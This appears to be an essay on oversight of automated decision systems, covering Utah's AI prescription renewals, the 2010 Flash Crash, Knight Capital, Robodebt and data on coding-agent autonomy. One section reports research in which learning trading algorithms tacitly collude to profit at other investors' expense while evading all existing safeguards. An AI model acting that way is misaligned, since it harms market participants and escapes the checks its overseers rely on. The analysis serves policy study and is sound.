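In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. Their main medical objection was that each renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who skip these checks may stay on outdated treatment for years. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that doctors also use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other problems.

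The commentary also describes the evidence before launch as limited. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care consultations. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints that patients can describe, whereas a prescription renewal can depend on a slow change the patient hasn't noticed, such as declining kidney function.

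The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller defence in May, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Researchers link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The office also argued that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suppose, because covering doctors often approve them in batches and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

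The argument about access is good, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to what this pilot can achieve. People miss doses for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and faster renewals help only those whose prescription has run out. The comparison with existing practice is stronger, though the office itself qualified it. A pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a missing medical history matters most in chronic illness.

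The same memorandum showed a weakness in the drug list. The office argued against requiring access to patients' health records, partly because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But it also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and a diuretic. All of these drugs were on the list at launch. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, but still serve those who decline.

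*Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck from the State of Utah, lists the removal of one drug, stronger requirements for health records and outside validation of the data. The first phase worked as intended here, because the objections led to changes while doctors were still checking every renewal.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The later slides mention new terms "to clarify liability".

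Before that change, a patient harmed by an unreviewed renewal would have faced a company that denied responsibility and a named prescriber who might never have seen the case. That comes close to a responsibility gap, even though the agreement preserved the right to sue. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not settled whether such a company bears a doctor's responsibility.

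Federal law is unsettled too. Utah cannot waive it, and the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

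### What 250 checked patients can reveal

If each case independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance that *n* cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate consistent with *n* error-free cases at 95 per cent confidence. This rate is close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call the result the rule of three. The same arithmetic produced the 14 million miles that a driverless car would need to drive without a serious crash.

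| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Serious errors that would mean in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A first phase with no serious errors would therefore not rule out a true rate of one serious error in every 83 patients. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. An AI that made a serious error once in 1,000 cases would have a 78 per cent chance of completing the first phase without one.

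The calculation also assumes that a reviewer would recognise every error. Doctors in the pilot used the information the AI had collected to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If that information omitted that a patient had started bleeding, the reviewer would not know and would agree with the AI. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and warned of automation bias among clinicians. It opposes letting the AI run alone without independent evidence.

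Testing 250 patients across 190 drugs also leaves very few cases per drug. The system may change after the test, too. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. This would help patients, but the earlier clean cases would be weaker evidence about the new version, since they came from a more cautious one.

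Monthly sampling would still miss most serious errors. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten serious errors, a 5 to 10 per cent sample would contain, on average, 0.5 to 1 of them. Reviewers could notice a sharp decline in quality, but the check would not help most of the affected patients.

A possible error rate of 3 per cent is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner, because the possible harm is smaller. In autumn 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor approving them in advance for only the first 100 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system covers only creams and other topical treatments, excludes severe acne and must choose from preapproved options.

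For the riskier drugs, testers could learn more by simulating dangerous cases than by waiting for real ones. They could give the AI 300 simulated patients on blood thinners, each with a warning sign of bleeding. If it caught all of them, its miss rate for such patients would probably be below 1 per cent. If one real patient in 200 had such a sign, the AI would then miss it in fewer than one patient in 20,000. Establishing that limit with ordinary cases would take 60,000 of them without a miss. But simulated patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones, and testers can include only the dangers they think of. To find the others, they would need to follow real patients' hospital records after their renewals.

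## Automated trading and the failures of 2010 and 2012

An automated trading error can do most of its damage before anyone finds the cause, because exchanges match orders within a fraction of a second. A disputed prescription renewal in Utah, by contrast, can wait until a doctor has read it.

Financial markets automated trading quickly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how electronic order books replaced trading floors, algorithms replaced the clerks who handled orders, and high-frequency traders became the main dealers on most exchanges by the late 2000s. These firms' computers trade many times a second and rarely hold large positions for long. Several of the main US safeguards came only after a crash in 2010, and one of them was already in force when a software fault nearly ruined a large broker in 2012.

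### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is a joint report by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied individual trades in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fall began in the E-mini, and each contract was then worth about $50,000.

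Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

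High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 futures contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3 per cent. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

The algorithm was set to sell in proportion to trading volume, as if volume were a sign of demand. But once outside buyers became scarce, the fast traders started passing contracts among themselves. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more. To match 9 per cent of that volume, the algorithm would have to sell about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times what those traders had absorbed. The official summary confirms that the algorithm had been selling faster as volume rose. This was a cascade, because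 each program was reacting to trades that other programs had produced. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds, and offers to buy dropped to $58 million.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Trading in individual stocks was still disrupted. Many trading firms had built pauses into their systems, and the sudden fall triggered these at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the data was wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading at worse prices, and others stayed out. Orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

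Many of these orders came from small investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a price fell too far. After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level, but an investor who had sold at half price fell short of that threshold and had to accept the loss.

### The dispute over the cause

The fund manager Waddell & Reed, which press reports identified as the seller, rejected the blame. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 per cent of the day's trading. But the day's total counts every resale between fast traders. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly two-fifths of the net total of more than 80,000 sold by investors who were reducing their holdings. The company's better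 defence is that the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising, so the size of the order cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on 6 May or in the three days before, and that their pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. This counts against the idea that the traders panicked, but their usual way of trading could still do harm. A program that sells whenever its holdings exceed a few thousand contracts is harmless on a normal day, yet on 6 May this kind of selling put 2,000 contracts back into a falling market. A test of that program on its own might have found nothing wrong.

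### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It had updated the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, in preparation for the New York Stock Exchange's launch of a programme for small investors' orders. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how the update went wrong.

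The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. From then on, Power Peg would trade without end if switched on.

Knight installed the update over several days, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Knight proceeded in steps, as in gradual delegation, but without the evidence that is supposed to justify each step.

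Before the market opened at 9:30 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. While the system went on trading, engineers searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which reactivated Power Peg there too.

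In 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop would have acted almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on senior staff watching a monitor. The monitor gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy, and the staff acted too late to contain the positions.

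The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight therefore bore most of the cost of its own error, although the error also gave other traders better or worse prices.

### Pauses, price bands and limits

The first three safeguards against such failures respond to prices on an exchange, and the last applies to each broker's own orders.

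| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Futures pause | Standing orders would push the E-mini more than 6 index points | No trades for five seconds, then an auction to restart |
| Single-stock circuit breaker, introduced in 2010 | A 10 per cent move within five minutes | Trading in that stock stops across US markets for five minutes |
| Price band | An order would trade outside a set range | Trading continues, but only inside the range |
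| Pre-trade limit | An order looks erroneous or would exceed the broker's credit or capital limit | The broker's system blocks the order |

The evidence for the futures pause is the most striking, because prices stopped falling when trading resumed. Traders could submit and cancel orders during the five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. But we can't tell from one recovery what prices would have done without the pause, and bargain hunters might have come back anyway. The pause also didn't help individual stocks, which hit their most absurd prices after it. Firms had each paused their own trading in those stocks while the market stayed open, which left it with fewer buyers.

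Price triggers would have been a weak defence against Knight's error. The SEC identified 37 stocks in which the price moved more than 10 per cent while Knight made up over half the trading. In most of the other 117, a circuit breaker set at 10 per cent would probably not have tripped, however large Knight's losses became. A pre-trade limit suits this kind of fault better because it checks the firm's own orders.

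The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in July 2011, had already made pre-trade limits mandatory. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the rule after a review that mostly listed its existing controls. Knight later paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC. The case supports automatic limits but gives little support for letting firms certify their own. It is hard to know how many errors such limits have prevented, since blocked orders attract little attention.

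### Cheaper trading, and who gained from it

Automated trading can benefit investors by narrowing the spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell a share. If the spread on a share narrows from four cents to two, someone who buys 500 shares and later sells them saves $10. Aldridge cites research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Other research found that high-frequency traders tend to trade against temporary pricing errors, which helps correct them.

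Some of the saving goes back to the fastest firms. When news changes the value of a share, existing quotes are briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach the exchange can buy or sell at the old price. Dealers widen their spreads to cover this risk, so ordinary investors help pay for the race. A study of the London Stock Exchange found that such races were frequent, lasted microseconds and made up a substantial share of trading. Kirilenko and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the E-mini, where high-frequency traders initiated 34 per cent of purchases overall but 58 per cent of the last purchases before a price rise.

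Taiwan offers a cleaner test of who benefits. Until 2020, its stock exchange matched orders in auctions every few seconds, so being a microsecond faster gave a trader no advantage. After it switched to continuous trading, small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But most of the benefit did not reach ordinary investors. Aldridge reports that faster traders took a larger share of it and that individuals who traded smaller companies' shares lost more than before. The market as a whole can therefore improve while some of its users do worse. Returning to auctions would also have a drawback, because prices cannot respond to news between auctions.

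### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules that people had written, but newer ones can learn their own strategies. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether such programs would compete. In their main simulation, two learning algorithms are given an asset's true value and set how much of it to trade. If both trade heavily, the price quickly moves to the true value and little profit is left. If both trade less, they share a larger profit at other investors' expense.

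Each algorithm keeps a table of values *Q*, one for every combination of a situation *s* and an order size *x*. After each trade it updates one entry:

*Q*(*s*, *x*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *x*) + α [π + ρ max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′)]

Here π is the profit from the trade, and the maximum is the best value in the table for the new situation *s*′. The baseline sets α, the weight on new experience, at 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profit, at 0.95. If an entry is 10, the trade earns 3 and the best next value is 8, the new estimate is 3 + 0.95 × 8 = 10.6, and the entry rises to 10.006. The algorithms mostly choose the order with the highest value, but early on they often try random ones.

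Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate. In markets with little random trading, they still earned about 10 per cent more than under competition, or about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. They limited their trading as long as prices moved moderately. After a large price move, which could mean that one of them had traded heavily, both traded heavily for about two rounds and then cut back again. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared.

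In noisier markets, a learning error produced the same outcome. When a large order lost money through bad luck, the algorithm gave it a low value and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the error. A lucky gain caused only a temporary error, because the algorithm repeated the order and its estimate moved toward the average result. Both algorithms became too cautious, which happened to be profitable for both. In both cases, the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate.

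Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. That is a fair objection to the word, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the conduct is called. The lack of agreement or intent also creates a legal difficulty, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither.

A stronger reason for doubt is how the algorithms learned. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one round a second. Faster methods may shorten this. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes a 2026 study by Frick in which newer pricing algorithms reached above-competitive prices with much less training. Hedge funds also train trading algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But the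 algorithms in the experiment learned against each other, and firms that train theirs separately might not arrive at matching strategies. The result shows that regulators should look for this behaviour, but it does not establish how common it is.

None of the safeguards in the table would detect it. Prices need not jump, and every firm could stay within its limits.

### Regulators and AI agents

Learning systems are already used in live markets. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in their experiment. AI agents that can choose and carry out a series of transactions would be a further step.

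The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system, devoted its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) report to AI. A year later, it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*.

Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank replied in April 2026 that it was already running simulations, with a focus on "herding". Herding means that many traders buy or sell the same thing at once. Agents built on the same model might do this because they respond to the same news in the same way. Testing for this before agents are widespread is an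 improvement on 2010, although a simulation can reveal only the reactions its designers allow for.

Another weakness is that many financial firms depend on the same technology companies. UK law allows the government to bring these companies under closer supervision. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in April that these powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Treasury expected to choose the first companies during 2026.

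### Advantages that other fields lack

The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so one system could halt trading for everyone at the same moment. The exchange also recorded every trade in order, which allowed Kirilenko and colleagues to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they behaved. Few other fields have a shared record of the order of events or a single place to halt activity. For example, no equivalent system can pause the automated weapons of rival armed forces.

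Stopping is also unusually safe in a market. A five-second pause in trading does investors little harm, whereas the cars that stalled during San Francisco's blackout became obstructions, and a patient whose prescription renewal is on hold may run out of medicine.

The ability to cancel trades is a limited advantage, because cancelling a trade takes a bargain away from the other party, and in 2010 some firms stopped trading partly because they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel. Still, unlike a collision or a harmful dose, a trade can be undone, because an exchange can return the money and shares to their owners.

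Pre-trade limits need none of these advantages, so other fields can copy them more easily. A company can cap what an AI agent may spend, delete or send, even if the agent works across hundreds of websites that no single organization controls. Knight's unused $2 million limit shows that the cap has to be in the system that carries out the agent's actions, where it can block them without waiting for someone to notice a problem.

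## Automated welfare debts in Australia

The Australian government took up to five years to cancel the debts that an automated system had wrongly raised against people who had received welfare payments, whereas exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of the Flash Crash the same day. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

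### How averaging produced false debts

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare service, which paid them less in fortnights when they earned more. The tax office had only the total that each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a full year.

The department's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period. If the average exceeded what a person had reported for a fortnight, and was high enough to reduce the payment, the software treated the person as overpaid. The department then told the person by letter to confirm or correct the income figures. Anyone who did not reply, or could not explain the difference, received a debt.

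Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job and lawfully claims benefits for the next six months. Her employer reports A$16,900 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. The software spreads this income evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$650 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$250 in each of those 13 fortnights. The department claims A$3,250, plus a 10 per cent penalty of A$325, although she owes nothing.

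The annual total in this example is correct, so she might well confirm it. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that people who confirmed their totals were not warned that the department would use their answer to raise a debt. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, reproduces the inquiry's overview. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

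### Removing the human check

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers chose the roughly 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted each recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. People had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officers could compel employers to provide records, but former employees could only ask for them, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

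Like Knight Capital, the department proceeded in steps without checking the results of each one. It ran pilots in 2015 and a limited release in 2016, which ended with about 1,000 people. It never properly evaluated the pilots, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact. That result should have stopped the rollout, because the system would average the income of people who did not respond. Instead, in September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

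### The warnings

The inquiry's overview and Murphy's judgment show that the government had repeated warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with social security law | The proposal to cabinet left out averaging and said that no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and a welfare organisation described false debts | The department paused the system for improvements, then resumed |
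| By May 2017 | About 29 tribunal decisions rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The department dealt with the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | The advice stayed in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone |

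People could appeal to the tribunal, but each successful appeal corrected only one debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them, and the department never appealed to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. Most people did not reach the tribunal. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated, which made it very hard to know what to challenge.

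The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report as proof of this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Ombudsman had relied on the organisation under investigation for much of the evidence, as California's regulator had with Cruise.

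Two recipients challenged the legality of their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt in the hope of ending her case. In the second case, *Amato*, the government had no argument left and agreed on 27 November to a declaration that the debt was invalid, so the case ended without a contested trial.

### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected through averaging and to cancel the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time it had held their money. When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy.

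The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to try to reopen the settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Beach (2026) approved the agreement in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

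People who repaid a debt based entirely on averaging can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss, or apply for more if they have evidence. The lawyers expect to finish paying the individually assessed claims by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Some of the harm cannot be repaired. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debts, and the new settlement covers bereaved people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

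The scheme also lost money. In the Department of Social Services' 2023 transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister quoted the inquiry's estimates that the scheme cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million. The government had planned to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled or refunded debts and the two settlements. Most of that is money the government had no legal right to claim.

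People chose Robodebt's rule and kept using it, so the scheme did not create a responsibility gap in the strict sense. But few of them faced consequences, and taxpayers are paying the compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

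### A simple rule, and a Dutch scandal that involved a model

Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division, and the software did not learn from the results, so it was not AI. It is still relevant to AI because the harm came from the authority that people gave the software. The department let it raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis, and most of them had no practical way to object. Even a much more capable system could not have worked out from annual totals alone which fortnights a person had worked.

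The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve a model that learned from data. From 2013 the tax authority used it to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, with Dutch nationality as one of the factors. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but the model gave them no reasons for a score. Over the years, the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the ruinous debts came from a harsh rule that made many parents repay a full year's benefit over a small mistake. Human review, which most Robodebt cases lacked, did not protect the parents. Neither did the country's highest administrative court, which accepted the repayment rule until 2019. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

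### Australian law in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would explain in plain language how a system works, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. A public body would audit the systems.

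Australia still has no such law in December 2026. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists it as still before parliament. The bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating decisions that call for discretion.

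Two narrower rules apply in the meantime. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials preparing new laws that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. This requirement is useful but would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt, because social security law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions. The law did not allow a debt calculated from income that nobody had shown the person earned in the relevant fortnight.

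The other rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. Privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information they use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). A person could learn that a program helps calculate debts, but a general policy would not explain how the program calculated her debt.

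Agencies are going ahead with automation before the framework is in place. Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) argues that new tools in aged care and disability services leave staff little capacity to override them. In October the employment department confirmed it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply the law. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

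### Wider and narrower powers elsewhere

Britain's data protection law used to forbid fully automated decisions with serious effects, with a few exceptions such as explicit consent or specific legal authority. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most of these decisions, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. This protection starts after the decision, so it depends on people noticing a mistake and having time to contest it.

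The European Union kept the general restriction, and in 2023 its highest court extended it by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling closes part of the gap Engin and Hand described, in which a tool is officially advisory but in practice determines the outcome.

Under a 2019 federal directive, Canadian agencies rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels. How much this helps depends on whether reviewers catch unfair outputs, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

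### Whether better systems would be fairer than officials

The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) argues that automation could make public services more efficient and accurate. The argument has merit, because overworked officials make mistakes and two of them may treat the same case differently, while software can apply one rule to everyone and record each step. Software could also use better data than Robodebt had, since most Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday. Those records would show that the woman in the example earned nothing after December, so she would receive no debt.

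But a system can be fairer in each case and still harm more people. Suppose officials review 20,000 files a year and wrongly raise a debt in 10 per cent of them, creating 2,000 false debts. A program that errs in only 2 per cent of cases but sends 20,000 letters a week would create about 20,800 a year. Tribunals, telephone lines and legal aid would have to handle about ten times as many complaints. Under Robodebt, the department planned for less contact with the public, then had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. It had expected to save money partly by leaving recipients to do the checking.

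The case for automation is therefore strongest where the government, rather than the recipient, loses money from a mistake, as when software approves a payment. For debts, software could look for mismatches while the agency still has to prove what a person earned. The Royal Commission also recommended that Centrelink's parent agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it.

Neither step would help the people who never object. To protect them, an agency could commit in advance to suspending the whole system after a set number of tribunal defeats on the same point, much as Weber and Taneja's agents lose a permission when people correct them too often. With a limit of 20 defeats, averaging would have stopped by May 2017, two and a half years before it did.

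## AI agents that act on computers

Robodebt's software could do little to people except raise debts against them. An AI agent on a computer chooses its own steps and can do whatever the files, passwords and accounts it can access allow. Programmers were the first to use such agents on a large scale. A coding agent reads a company's software, changes it, runs tests and can put the new version into service. California grants driverless cars authority in stages, but no regulator does this for coding agents, so each user or employer decides how closely to supervise them.

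### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources of data. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the public interface that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. This sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers could not link separate calls into sessions.

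By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking by switching to full auto-approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had used it for 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

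Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step in advance and instead intervene when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence that someone prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, in which case part of the rise in auto-approval comes from their leaving rather than from users changing how they supervise.

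Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These stops limit the agent's autonomy when it is uncertain, but they don't prevent mistakes it makes confidently.

In the wider sample, 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67 per cent of calls) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent).

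Claude assigned all of these labels. When the researchers checked some by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower. The label "irreversible" is also hard to assign, because deleting a file can be disastrous without a backup, and a single tool call may not show whether one exists.

### The deployment overhang

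The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic argues that capability alone therefore cannot explain the increase, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

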